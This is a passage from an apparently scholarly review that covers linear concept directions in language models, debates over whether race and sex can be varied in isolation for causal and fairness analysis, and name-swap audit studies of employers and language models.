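This result weakens the argument that the geometry must exist because it lets a model change one level of a hierarchy at a time. It doesn't affect the steering results, since adding a vector has the same effect however the geometry arose. The theory directly covers only word2vec. Nava and Wyart show that the same pattern appears in Gemma, but they don't show that training produces it in the same way.

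Edits in earlier layers can test whether a change at one level of a hierarchy carries through to the levels above. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* describes such edits for prompts like "Paris is part of", subtracting a direction for France and adding one for Germany. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits made the new parent more likely than the old one in 56% of cases, averaged over five domains, compared with 0.14% for random directions. They worked much less well for research topics, succeeding in 12% to 19% of cases across four models.

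Moving Paris to Japan should change its continent, but moving it to Germany should not. Edits to the direct parent, here the country, had only partly consistent effects on higher levels such as the continent. When an edit fails to carry over, the model's answers can place a city in both Japan and Europe. Concepts that cannot vary independently in the world may therefore vary somewhat independently inside a model.

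### Eight languages

Languages are mutually exclusive but resemble one another to different degrees, so they are a useful test of partial separation. *When Language Representations Interact* examines 28 contrasts between four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), taken two at a time, in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal.

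In a leave-one-out test on Qwen3-4B, word pairs for contrasts such as English–French clearly aligned with one another. Dutch–Swedish pairs aligned less well, though still better than random words. The obvious explanation is that the two languages are similar, but there are others. The Dutch and Swedish words came from Google Translate, while the English, German, French and Spanish words came from a bilingual lexicon. The models also probably saw less Dutch and Swedish in training. Some words, such as "hand", are the same in both languages, so their difference vector is zero.

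The overlap between contrasts mostly followed known relationships. The Italian ⇒ Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, although it was computed without either language. Contrasts involving German overlapped with capitalization, as they had in LLaMA-2. This overlap is a case of the second premise. The pattern of overlaps is better evidence than near-orthogonality, which the paper acknowledges could result from high dimensionality and whitening.

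The four languages of each family also formed a tetrahedron roughly orthogonal to a direction for the whole family, with similar languages closer together. These distances are more informative than the shape, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

Steering shifted the log-odds of individual words in the expected direction, and stronger steering shifted them further. But it gave only limited control over generated text, and the results depended heavily on context and on how words split into tokens. A vector at the last layer can make French tokens more likely at each step, but many French tokens also begin English words, and a fluent French sentence requires a long series of compatible choices.

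The study describes its translations as "approximate counterfactual pairs" and a practical substitute for ideal interventions. It suggests that comparing texts with the same content in each language would be better controlled. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet and are Indo-European, so results might differ for contrasts such as English–Japanese.

### Are joy and sadness opposites?

If joy and sadness are two ends of one scale, neither can change while the other stays fixed. If they are two separate scales, a text can express both, either or neither. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique in the previous section, assumes a single scale. The critics therefore objected when their plot made joy and sadness look orthogonal, and concluded that such a space would make steering in both directions impossible.

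Park, the disputed work's first author, replied that the plot used a vector for sadness and one for all emotions, but none for joy. Vectors for joy and sadness estimated from the critics' word lists had a cosine similarity of 0.22. This is about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so the two vectors are somewhat similar, rather than orthogonal or opposite.

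Vectors for opposite emotions can have a positive cosine similarity because they share a component for emotion in general. For example, if the first coordinate represents emotion in general and the second represents joy as opposed to sadness, joy might be at (5, 4) and sadness at (5, −4). Their cosine similarity is 9/41, or about 0.22. But this depends on the origin. If we measure from their average, (5, 0), they become (0, 4) and (0, −4), and their similarity is −1. We can also steer in both directions, because adding joy minus sadness, (0, 8), favours joyful words over sad ones and subtracting it does the reverse.

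Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used the second kind of origin. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the model's internal vectors for each emotion, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. The resulting vectors for joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. The main axis of variation accounted for 26% of the variance, ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness.

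Subtracting a mean can create opposites artificially. If *k* vectors have equal lengths and every pair is equally similar, subtracting their mean gives each pair a cosine similarity of −1/(*k* − 1). This is −1 for two emotions but only −0.006 for 171, so the negative similarity in Claude probably reflects a real contrast. That similarity doesn't contradict the figure of 0.22, which was measured in a different model, at a different layer and from a different origin.

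Psychologists have had a similar dispute about human emotion. In one model, feelings lie on a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, so nobody can be happy and sad at once. Another model has separate scales for positive and negative feelings. *Eliciting mixed emotions* (Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett, 2015) combined 63 experiments that tried to produce mixed feelings and found a moderate to large effect (standardized size 0.77). In one study described in *Challenge and Threat*, students were more likely to report both happiness and sadness on the day they moved out of university than on a typical day.

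The effect in the meta-analysis was larger when researchers asked people about their feelings directly, so what participants expected to feel may account for part of it. Some theorists also hold that people switch quickly between the two feelings rather than feeling both at once. This matters less for a language model, because a passage about leaving home can contain words for both feelings whatever the writer felt. A passage can also describe a happy person and a sad one. Sofroniew and colleagues tested sentences in which two people had different emotions, and found that a later mention of either person reactivated the vector for that person's emotion.

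Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different concepts. Joy ⇒ sadness is a single contrast, with joy at one end and sadness at the other. The presence of joy and the presence of sadness are two concepts that can vary separately. "Nostalgia", which the critics listed under sadness, arguably expresses both.

Separating every emotion from every other is less plausible. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found that language models represent emotions in a low-dimensional space, and that this structure carried over to eight datasets in five languages. If many emotions share a few dimensions, most of them cannot change without changing others.

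### Separable within a domain or to a degree

A defender of concept directions can accept much of this and still claim that two concepts may be separable within one domain, even if no direction works everywhere. The direction for sex computed from deer failed to change a portrait of a nurse, but one computed from humans succeeded. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* supports this claim for hierarchies. The information that affected the models' answers lay mostly in low-dimensional subspaces, a different one for each domain, although the arrangement inside them was similar. If the claim is right, a researcher who has tested a direction on places can't assume that it works for organisms.

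Another reply is that separability comes in degrees. The language study reports how much each pair of contrasts overlaps instead of sorting pairs into separable and inseparable, so a researcher can decide how much overlap is acceptable. Some overlap between French and Spanish would hardly matter in a tool that only has to distinguish French from English, but it could be serious in a translation system. An average is not enough to make this decision, because large effects on individual words can cancel out, as they do with the mammals and reptiles.

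### Separating a chosen set of concepts

A researcher may also need to separate a concept from only a short list of others. Whether the data allow this depends on identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same in every model that fits the data. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each observation, such as a picture, comes from a hidden vector *Z* through an unknown function. A concept is a direction *a*, and its value is the dot product *a*·*Z*. The researcher has one general dataset and several filtered ones, such as pictures of dark red objects.

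They prove that the data determine the chosen concepts under these assumptions:

- The unknown function is differentiable and never turns two hidden vectors into the same observation.
- No concept's direction is a combination of the others'.
- Each filter selects on noisy readings of its concepts' values, with Gaussian noise of a fixed variance.
- The filters combine the concepts and their values in sufficiently varied ways. In particular, for any two concepts, some dataset filters on the first without filtering on the second.

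Typically, *n* + 2 datasets are enough to recover *n* concepts, up to their order, scale and zero point. For five concepts in a hidden space of 1,000 dimensions, this means seven datasets, while recovering the whole hidden vector would generally take about 1,000.

The concepts may be correlated. Filtering the earlier set of 200 nurses and engineers for women raises the share of female nurses from 45% to 86% and the share of female engineers from 7.5% to 14%. Both shares grow by the same factor of 1.9 because the filter depends only on gender. Comparing the filtered set with the full one can therefore isolate gender, whereas the difference in means between women and men also included occupation.

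The first assumption is hard to satisfy for text because it requires every passage to reveal the value of each concept, and many passages about a nurse don't indicate the nurse's gender. The theorem also recovers only the *n* chosen concepts. We can use it to look for a vector that changes the reading of one concept and keeps the other *n* − 1 fixed, but that vector could still change anything outside the chosen set.

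Rajendran and colleagues saw such side effects when they steered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model towards truthful answers. Steering with the average difference between true and false answers to the same questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 25.7% to 28.8%. Giving more weight to pairs that resembled the question raised it to 29.5%. But the model's prediction loss also rose, from 2.16 to 2.41 with the first method and 2.61 with the second, so steering changed more than truthfulness.

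They justify the average by arguing that, in a diverse set of pairs, all differences other than truthfulness cancel. As with word pairs, a confound that the pairs share does not cancel.

### Recovering a concept from impure pairs

Even if no pair changes gender alone, several kinds of pair together may be enough to identify its direction. The following is a simple linear case, separate from the theorem about filtered datasets. Suppose job titles differ in gender and frequency, while first names differ in gender and the typical age of their bearers. The coordinates are gender, frequency and age:

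| Kind of pair | First difference vector | Second difference vector |
|---|---|---|
| Job titles | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| First names | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |

The average of the four vectors is (1.25, 0.75, 0.5), which is 36° from the gender direction. But the two job-title vectors span a plane that contains the gender and frequency directions, and the two name vectors span a plane that contains the gender and age directions. The planes meet in the line along (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the gender direction.

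This works only if the three directions are independent and the mixture varies within each kind of pair. If both job-title vectors were multiples of (1, 2, 0), they would span only a line, which would not contain the gender direction. Real difference vectors also contain noise, so their planes would only come close to meeting, and a researcher would need many pairs to estimate them.

Most importantly, gender must be the only change that the two kinds of pair have in common. If feminine names were also rarer than masculine ones, the name vectors would span a space containing gender, frequency and age. That space would share a plane with the space spanned by the job-title vectors, so the pairs could not be used to distinguish gender from a mixture of gender and rarity.

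## Whether gender and race can be varied in isolation

Combining several kinds of impure pair can isolate gender only if gender can change on its own, which is far from obvious for people. Statisticians, lawyers and philosophers have argued for forty years about whether it makes sense to ask what would have happened to someone if their race or sex had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

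American courts routinely consider the effect of varying one trait in isolation. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 ruling on sex discrimination at work, in which the Supreme Court described its test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Park and colleagues similarly define a concept as a factor of variation that one can change in isolation.

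### No causation without manipulation

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland published the motto "No causation without manipulation", which he and Donald Rubin had once made up, as Greiner, in *Causation and Manipulation*, recounts. In their framework, a cause is a treatment that a unit, such as a patient, could either receive or not. The effect on unit *u* is

*Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*)

where *Y*ₜ(*u*) is the outcome with the treatment and *Y*꜀(*u*) the outcome without it. If a patient's headache would last one hour with aspirin and four hours without, the effect of aspirin is −3 hours. Both outcomes have to describe the same patient.

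Holland thought that attributes such as race and sex fail this requirement. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) quotes a passage in which he writes that an attribute can change only if the unit also changes and is no longer the same unit. On his view, "she did not get the loan because she is a woman" can describe a difference between women and men, but not an effect of being a woman.

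Timing causes a second problem. If race is a treatment that begins at birth, a person's schooling, job and accent all come afterwards and may be among its effects. A researcher who holds them fixed removes any part of the effect that passes through them. Letting them vary means comparing two whole lives, which is weak evidence of what a particular employer did on a particular day.

Critics of Holland usually reply that he mistakes a practical limit for a theoretical one. Nobody can move the Moon, but it causes the tides. Kohler-Hausmann cites the economist James Heckman, who argues that we can define an effect even if we can't measure it. Holland could answer that race is a necessary property of a person, so nobody could have been a different race, whereas the Moon could have been somewhere else. But that is a claim about what makes someone the same person, and statistics can't establish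 it.

Holland's *Causation and Race* (2003) argues that race still matters in causal research, mainly through its interaction with real treatments. If tutoring raises the pass rate by 10 points in one racial group and 2 points in another, tutoring is the cause, and race helps describe how its effect varies.

### An applicant identical except for race

Kohler-Hausmann thinks that this debate is about the wrong problem. Her objection would stand even if we could change someone's race at will. It has five steps:

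1. The usual test defines discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race while the person stays otherwise identical.
2. The test therefore needs a boundary between race, which changes, and everything else, which stays the same.
3. Race is not a biological trait. Slavery, colonization, segregation and immigration law turned features such as skin colour into signs of a social position, and that position, with its meanings, is what race is. (This is the constructivist view, which she says most academics and judges claim to hold.)
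4. A person's social position affects what their other characteristics mean, so changing the position changes those as well.
5. There is therefore no such thing as the same person with only their race changed. We can describe such a person only by reducing race to its signs, and step 3 rules that out.

Her example for the fourth step is a researcher who wants to send employers two applications, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, that show the same education. The researcher has several options:

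| What both applications list | What still differs |
|---|---|
| A high school diploma | Segregation and neglect have made average school quality differ between Black and white neighbourhoods, so the employer may assume that the schools differed |
| A diploma from the same well-known, mostly white school | The Black applicant is an exception there, and the employer may speculate about why |
| A diploma from the same integrated school | Few schools in the city may be integrated, and those may separate students internally |
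| The same test score | The test measures developed abilities, and the environments in which people develop them differ by race |

These four experiments could each give a different result. "Identical except for race" doesn't specify which one to run. Choosing one requires knowledge of how schools and employers work, and a view about which differences an employer may fairly consider.

The example supports the fourth step well, but it doesn't establish the fifth. Kohler-Hausmann needs the employer's different readings of the same diploma to be part of what race is, but someone could accept the whole table and still say that race caused those readings. They would then be effects of race, and an experiment that measures them would be working as intended.

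### What sex causes and what it consists of

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop this distinction with a well-known case. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied to its graduate schools. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal diagrams, describes the case with two equations, where *S* is sex, *D* the choice of department and *A* the admission decision:

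*D* = *f*(*S*)

*A* = *g*(*S*, *D*)

Pearl takes discrimination to be the direct effect of sex. To find it, we set *D* to mathematics for everyone, switch *S* from male to female in the second equation, and see whether *A* changes. This requires modularity, the assumption that we can replace one equation without altering the others. Changing who applies to the mathematics department must not change how sex affects admission there.

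Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails because mathematics is "a male-y thing". Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people expect men, more than women, to study mathematics. If equal numbers of men and women applied, sex would have a different meaning, and we would have no reason to expect admissions officers to respond to it the same way.

They compare this to being Catholic. Going to Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what Catholicism consists of, not effects of it in the way that a broken window is the effect of a thrown stone. An individual Catholic can reject papal infallibility, but if all Catholics attended synagogue on Saturday instead of Mass on Sunday, we could not assume that "Catholic" still had its old effects. Similarly, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule doesn't show how water behaves with one atom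 fewer, because what remains is a hydroxide ion.

Park and colleagues' definition can't capture this kind of dependence. It requires only that every combination of values have an output, and there are both women in mathematics departments and male nurses. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such people exist, but their claim is about the categories. Two concepts can therefore be causally separable in Park and colleagues' sense and inseparable in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's.

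Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is more than a physical trait. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it lacks the particular wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes have no social meaning. If sex were only a physical trait, rejecting women would be no different from rejecting people with attached earlobes.

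That is a good argument about why discrimination is wrong, but a weaker one about causes. Forging a signature is wrong only because of the social practice of signing things, but we can still ask whether the bank would have paid without the signature. Similarly, rejecting a woman could be wrong because of the whole social meaning of sex, even if one word on a form caused the decision.

### Changing what the decision-maker sees

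James Greiner and Donald Rubin made a reply of this kind in 2011, which Kohler-Hausmann sets out in detail before rejecting it. Their unit of study is the decision-maker, such as an employer or police officer, rather than the applicant. The treatment is the race that the decision-maker perceives, which an experimenter can vary.

This solves both of Holland's problems, because an employer remains the same employer whichever application arrives, and the treatment begins at a definite moment. In a traffic stop, the car's speed before the officer saw the driver precedes the treatment, so a researcher can hold it fixed. The driver's manner during the stop comes afterwards and may be a response to the officer's behavior, so the researcher should let it vary. The method also fits a common view of responsibility, that an officer should answer for what happens at the stop but not for the history that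 shaped the driver's life.

Using a cue to isolate the effect of race requires several assumptions. The cue has to bring the same idea of race to mind in every decision-maker, and it can't matter whether the cue is a face, a name or a voice. One decision-maker's choice also can't depend on which applicants the others saw.

Kohler-Hausmann answers that Greiner and Rubin have only moved the impossible comparison into the employer's mind, because the employer doesn't perceive a neutral list of qualifications and then add a race to it, any more than people think of Germany and Uruguay as the same territory with different labels. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) returned to the question because perceived race has become the most common definition of race in causal research. Researchers commonly equate its effect with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of race,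 so their estimates could decide whether a discrimination claim succeeds in court.

However, Kohler-Hausmann calls the experiments important and valuable, and accepts that they can provide evidence of discrimination. She objects to describing the result as the effect of race alone. Both sides therefore agree that changing the cue is a well-defined intervention, but disagree about what to call the thing it changes.

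In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Weinberger proposes that the relevant intervention is on signals of race. This description is more accurate than "perceived race", because an experimenter controls the name on an application but not how the reader interprets it. It leaves open what counts as a signal of race, and answering that requires social knowledge.

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (2016), Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can change. They describe two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures their response. The other compares members of the same racial group who differ in one element, such as where they live.

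This reply accepts that race is a social construct and still gives researchers something definite to measure. Its weakness is that the elements may not have separate effects. Suppose the chance of an interview depends on an applicant's name and neighbourhood as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Name typical of group A | 12% | 11% |
| Name typical of group B | 10% | 6% |

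Starting from the top left, changing the name lowers the score by 2 points and changing the neighbourhood lowers it by 1, but changing both lowers it by 6. The remaining 3 points are an interaction between the two changes, like the interaction term for "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Kohler-Hausmann makes this objection in general terms when she says that a category's effects may come from how its parts are organized. A researcher can still measure the interaction by testing all four combinations, so it doesn't make the study meaningless. With ten elements, though, that would mean testing 1,024 combinations.

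### Counterfactual fairness

The same dispute reached machine learning when Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test for automated decisions. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For someone with protected attribute *A* = *a* and other observed characteristics *x*, this means

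P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a′*) = *y* | *x*, *a*)

for every decision *y* and every other possible value *a′*. *Ŷ*(*a′*) is the decision that the same person would have received with *A* set to *a′*.

In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose liking for red cars is *X* = *A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for members of this group and 0 for everyone else, and *U* is aggressiveness. A member with *U* = 2 has *X* = 3. If the same driver were not in the group, *X* would be 2 and they would pay less, so a price based on *X* is unfair even though the insurer never uses race. A price based on *U* is fair because *U* would still be 2.

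The driver's taste in cars changes along with race here, because the definition holds fixed only what race does not cause. It doesn't ask for a person who is identical except for race, which answers the simplest version of the constructivist objection. But somebody still has to decide what race does not cause. When Kusner and colleagues applied their method to 21,790 law students, one of their models assumed that each student has some amount of "knowledge", unrelated to race and sex, that influences grades and test scores. The counterfactual student has different scores but the same knowledge. A constructivist would question whether a person who had lived with another race would know the same things, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data generally cannot test such assumptions.

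They also reply directly to the objection by calling an idealized intervention on race a "notational shortcut" for several more specific interventions. Each may be possible, even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For example, changing the name on a job application acts on one aspect of race.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, think that this merely justifies a mathematically convenient assumption. They argue that we have to know what race is before we can intervene on it or on the perception of it. They consider three views. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct, we may not be able to change it separately from the injustices that define it. The third view, that race is a biological trait, would suit the method but is scientifically outdated.

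Kasirzadeh and Smart also point out that a counterfactual has no definite truth value until we say which imaginary situations are similar enough to the real one. Take "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." We could imagine Nora with a different surname on her form, or with different parents and a childhood in another part of town. The statement may be true in one of these situations and false in the other. They therefore give designers a list of questions to answer first, including what the designers take race to be, what they are holding fixed, and why.

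Their dilemma assumes too much, since a list of specific interventions need not treat race as biological. For example, someone can change only a surname without making any claim about genes. But if "changing race" is shorthand for such a list, the phrase is unclear without the list, and Kusner and colleagues don't supply it.

### Red, crimson and scarlet

Mossé and colleagues provide a way to write the list down. They borrow an example from philosophy in which a bird learns to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, we can explain the peck by the object being crimson or by its being red. These explanations don't compete, since crimson is a shade of red. Turning a red object blue always means giving it a particular shade of blue, but this is no reason to doubt that redness makes the bird peck.

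Mossé and colleagues treat race as a high-level variable and the attributes and social relations that constitute it as low-level ones. A mapping, which they call an alignment, specifies which low-level values count as which race. On this account, race causes an outcome if changing race, by changing the low-level variables aligned with it, changes the outcome. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are then right that we can't change race without changing its constituents, but race can still be a cause. According to Mossé and colleagues, the mistake was to put race and its constituents side by side in one diagram, as if they were separate things.

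The bird is an easy case because it responds the same way to every shade of red. An employer may respond differently to a name, an accent and an address, so "changing race" could have several effects. Mossé and colleagues' strict condition requires that all low-level changes with the same high-level description have the same high-level effect. A looser version requires only that the average effect be very close to almost all of the individual effects. If the effects vary widely, no single figure for "the effect of race" describes them well.

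This answers the formal objection but leaves open what belongs in the alignment. For example, the school on a diploma could be treated as part of an applicant's race or held fixed. Mossé and colleagues say that such choices require moral judgement, and claim only that their framework makes the choices explicit so that people can dispute them.

### A word's gender and a person's

Words have gender in a different sense from people. Grammatical gender determines which forms of other words go with a noun. The French word "sentinelle" ("sentry") is grammatically feminine even when the sentry is a man. Referential gender concerns whom a word can describe. As titles, "queen" refers to a woman and "king" to a man. English nouns have almost no grammatical gender, so "king" and "queen" differ in referential gender, while the French "roi" and "reine" differ in both.

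Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish a person's physical features, which they call "sex", from the social meanings and practices associated with those features, usually called "gender". They relabel a box in Pearl's diagram from "Gender" to "Sex" because they think researchers had the physical features in mind.

Holland's requirement is easy to meet for words. We can change "The old king died in his sleep" to "The old queen died in her sleep" without asking what a particular king would have been like as a woman. The unit is the language model, which stays the same while we change its input. This resembles Greiner and Rubin's move from the applicant to the decision-maker, but it works better because we can observe both results. We can run the model on both sentences from the same starting point, whereas an employer who has read one application can't go back and read the other first.

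When we changed "king" to "queen", we also had to decide whether to change "his" to "her". We did, because "The old queen died in his sleep" would mean something else. In a longer text, we would also have to decide about names, titles and physical details such as a beard. One advantage of Park and colleagues' word pairs is that single tokens avoid this problem. Their definition needs only two words and two stored vectors, so it would be well-defined even if every claim about what a particular man would have been like as a woman were nonsense.

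### Which gender does the direction represent?

The difference between two word vectors can be well defined and still be mislabeled. Kohler-Hausmann distinguishes a sign from what it has come to mean. Swapping "king" for "queen" changes the sign, but a language model learns its vectors from how people use signs, so the difference between the two vectors can include what people associate with men and women as well as the sex of the monarch.

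A gender direction computed from word pairs might also point slightly from "engineer" to "nurse". Whether that is an error depends on what we mean by gender. If the direction is supposed to represent whether a text refers to a woman or a man, the occupational part is a confound and should be removed. If it is supposed to represent gender as a social position, a constructivist would say that expectations about work are part of gender, and that removing them reduces gender to a label. Measuring the vectors can't settle this, because both descriptions fit the same numbers.

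Park and colleagues' definition favours the first meaning. It requires changing gender while holding fixed everything separable from it, which in their sense includes occupation. A direction that met the definition exactly would represent referential gender and leave out most of what makes gender important to a sociologist. It is reasonable to want such a direction for steering a model from "he" to "she", but its lack of gender stereotypes would not show that the model has none.

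Mossé and colleagues' looser condition suggests a test of the name. Each word pair is one particular way to change gender, as crimson to cyan is one way to change red to blue. The name is justified, for a given outcome, if the different ways have nearly the same effect on it. These invented numbers show how much the log-odds of two later choices might change after three swaps in a prompt:

| Swap | "Her" over "his" | "Nurse" over "engineer" |
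|---|---|---|
| "he" ⇒ "she" | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| "uncle" ⇒ "aunt" | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| "landlord" ⇒ "landlady" | +2.9 | −0.2 |
| Average | +3.0 | +0.4 |

For pronouns, every swap has about the same effect, so it makes sense to speak of the effect of changing gender. For occupations, the effects differ, and it would be more accurate to report each one than the average. The same set of pairs can therefore justify the word "gender" in a claim about pronouns but not in one about occupations. Even when the swaps agree, they may share a confound.

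Race is harder than gender to study with word pairs. English has no everyday pairs like "he" and "she" that differ only in the person's race. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and many writers mention a character's race only when the character is not white, so adding "white" to a sentence makes it unusual in a way that adding "Black" may not. First names often suggest age, religion and class as well as race. Rehill (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning*, distinguishes a construct, such as race, from the variable used to represent it. In those terms, a vector computed from two lists of first names is a direction for those names. To call it a direction for race, a researcher would need to show that other signals, such as explicit descriptions or dialect, give nearly the same direction.

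## Swapping names and pronouns as a test of gender and race

Researchers can test how a decision-maker responds to signals of race or gender without settling whether a person's race or gender could change on its own. They take a text such as a job application, replace the name or pronouns, keep everything else the same and record the response. The method works on employers and language models.

### Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal

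The best-known experiment of this kind is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random had a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other had a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

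To choose first names, the researchers searched Massachusetts birth certificates for names much more common in one group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name, and dropped a few, including Maurice and Jerome, that many people did not take to be Black. This table shows how often employers called back:

| | Weaker résumés | Stronger résumés | All |
|---|---|---|---|
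| White-sounding names | 8.50% | 10.79% | 9.65% |
| Black-sounding names | 6.19% | 6.70% | 6.45% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 2.31 | 4.09 | 3.20 |

Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, an advantage equal to about eight extra years of work experience. Names were assigned at random, so other differences between the résumés cannot plausibly explain the gap. The gap was wider for stronger résumés than for weaker ones, which suggests that a name's effect depends on the rest of the text. But if we treat the callbacks as independent, the difference between these two gaps is only a little larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

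Bertrand and Mullainathan note that, strictly speaking, they measured the effects of "the racial soundingness of names", not of race. They preferred names to other signals, such as membership in a minority organization, because they thought membership would convey more than race, but names also convey more than race.

### What people infer from a name

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people online which race or ethnicity, if any, they associated with various names. He took first names from New York birth records, which also gave the mothers' education. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the boys given the name had Black mothers. But 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'.

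| Education of the mothers who chose the name | Black names perceived as Black | White names perceived as white |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

(The figures for white names are low partly because some respondents saw them with Black or Hispanic surnames.)

The names that signal "Black" most clearly are the ones that less educated mothers choose, so a researcher who keeps only those names also selects for social class. Using Black names typical of educated families reduces that problem but weakens the signal of race.

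A weak signal of race can also look like an effect of class. Suppose employers respond only to race, and believing an applicant to be Black lowers the chance of an interview by 4 percentage points. If employers recognized names at the rates in the table and never took a white name to be Black, the gap would be 3.7 points for names from the least educated mothers and 2.4 points for names from the most educated mothers. Employers would seem to penalize working-class Black applicants more.

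Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callback rate with the education of the mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. This is evidence against a class explanation of their result, although the mothers' actual education is only a rough guide to what an employer assumes about an applicant's background. Crabtree et al. (2022) point out that many studies of name perception check whether people recognize the intended race without looking closely at what else a name signals.

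Names can also suggest age, religion and region. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used three published lists of names in prompts for language models. The names for white men include Yitzchok, which suggests an Orthodox Jewish family, and Colt, which may suggest the rural West. The names for Black women include Fatou, which is common in Muslim West Africa, and Hattie and Minnie, which suggest someone born long ago. These readings are informal, but a language model could easily have learned the same associations.

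### Names and explicit statements in prompts

Tonneau and colleagues compared names with three other cues to a user's race or gender. They started with 14,440 questions about health, salaries and the law whose answers should not depend on either. They then added a note giving the user's name (e.g. "User name is Tyrone"), a note stating the user's group (e.g. "User is a Black male"), or an earlier conversation with a user from one group. For race, they also translated the questions into African American English. They tested the resulting 14.8 million prompts on LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

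Different cues often led to opposite conclusions. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, for each task and model. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, this ratio ranged from 0.959 with one cue to 1.024 with another. Eight of the nine combinations of task and model had at least one pair of cues that clearly pointed in opposite directions for race, and eight did for gender. The differences were mostly a few per cent, and when names were the cue, Black and white users usually got nearly the same outcome.

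One might take that last result as good news, but the models may not have recognized the names. When the researchers asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts, they identified Black users at these rates:

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
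| Earlier conversations | Under 2% | 0% | Under 1% |

The choice of names matters, since GPT-5.2 recognized the race associated with names on one list about four times as often as on another. A model's stated guess is an imperfect measure of what it represents internally. But if a model rarely connects a name with race, its equal treatment of the names is weak evidence of how it would treat people whose race it knew.

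The cue can also change a model's answer when the model doesn't infer the user's race. OLMo2 never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers, so it may have responded to the wording itself.

In another analysis, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much each cue changed the answer to each question, compared with no cue, and correlated the changes. The correlation was about 0.99 for Black names from different lists, although the lists had few names in common, but it was also about 0.99 between Black and white names. Most of the change therefore probably came from adding a name at all, so the high correlation among Black names is not strong evidence of a shared response to race. As with the shuffled word pairs, agreement within one group is informative only when compared with agreement across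 groups.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper contrast between names and explicit statements. The study covered seven models, 1,666 questions and about 10.5 million responses. It compared groups by gender, race and age on each of eight tasks, for 24 comparisons in total. Only 1 of the 24 showed a significant difference between groups when a name appeared in the system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation), but 20 did when the user stated the attribute directly. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that most models showed less bias in moral dilemmas with names than with explicit descriptions.

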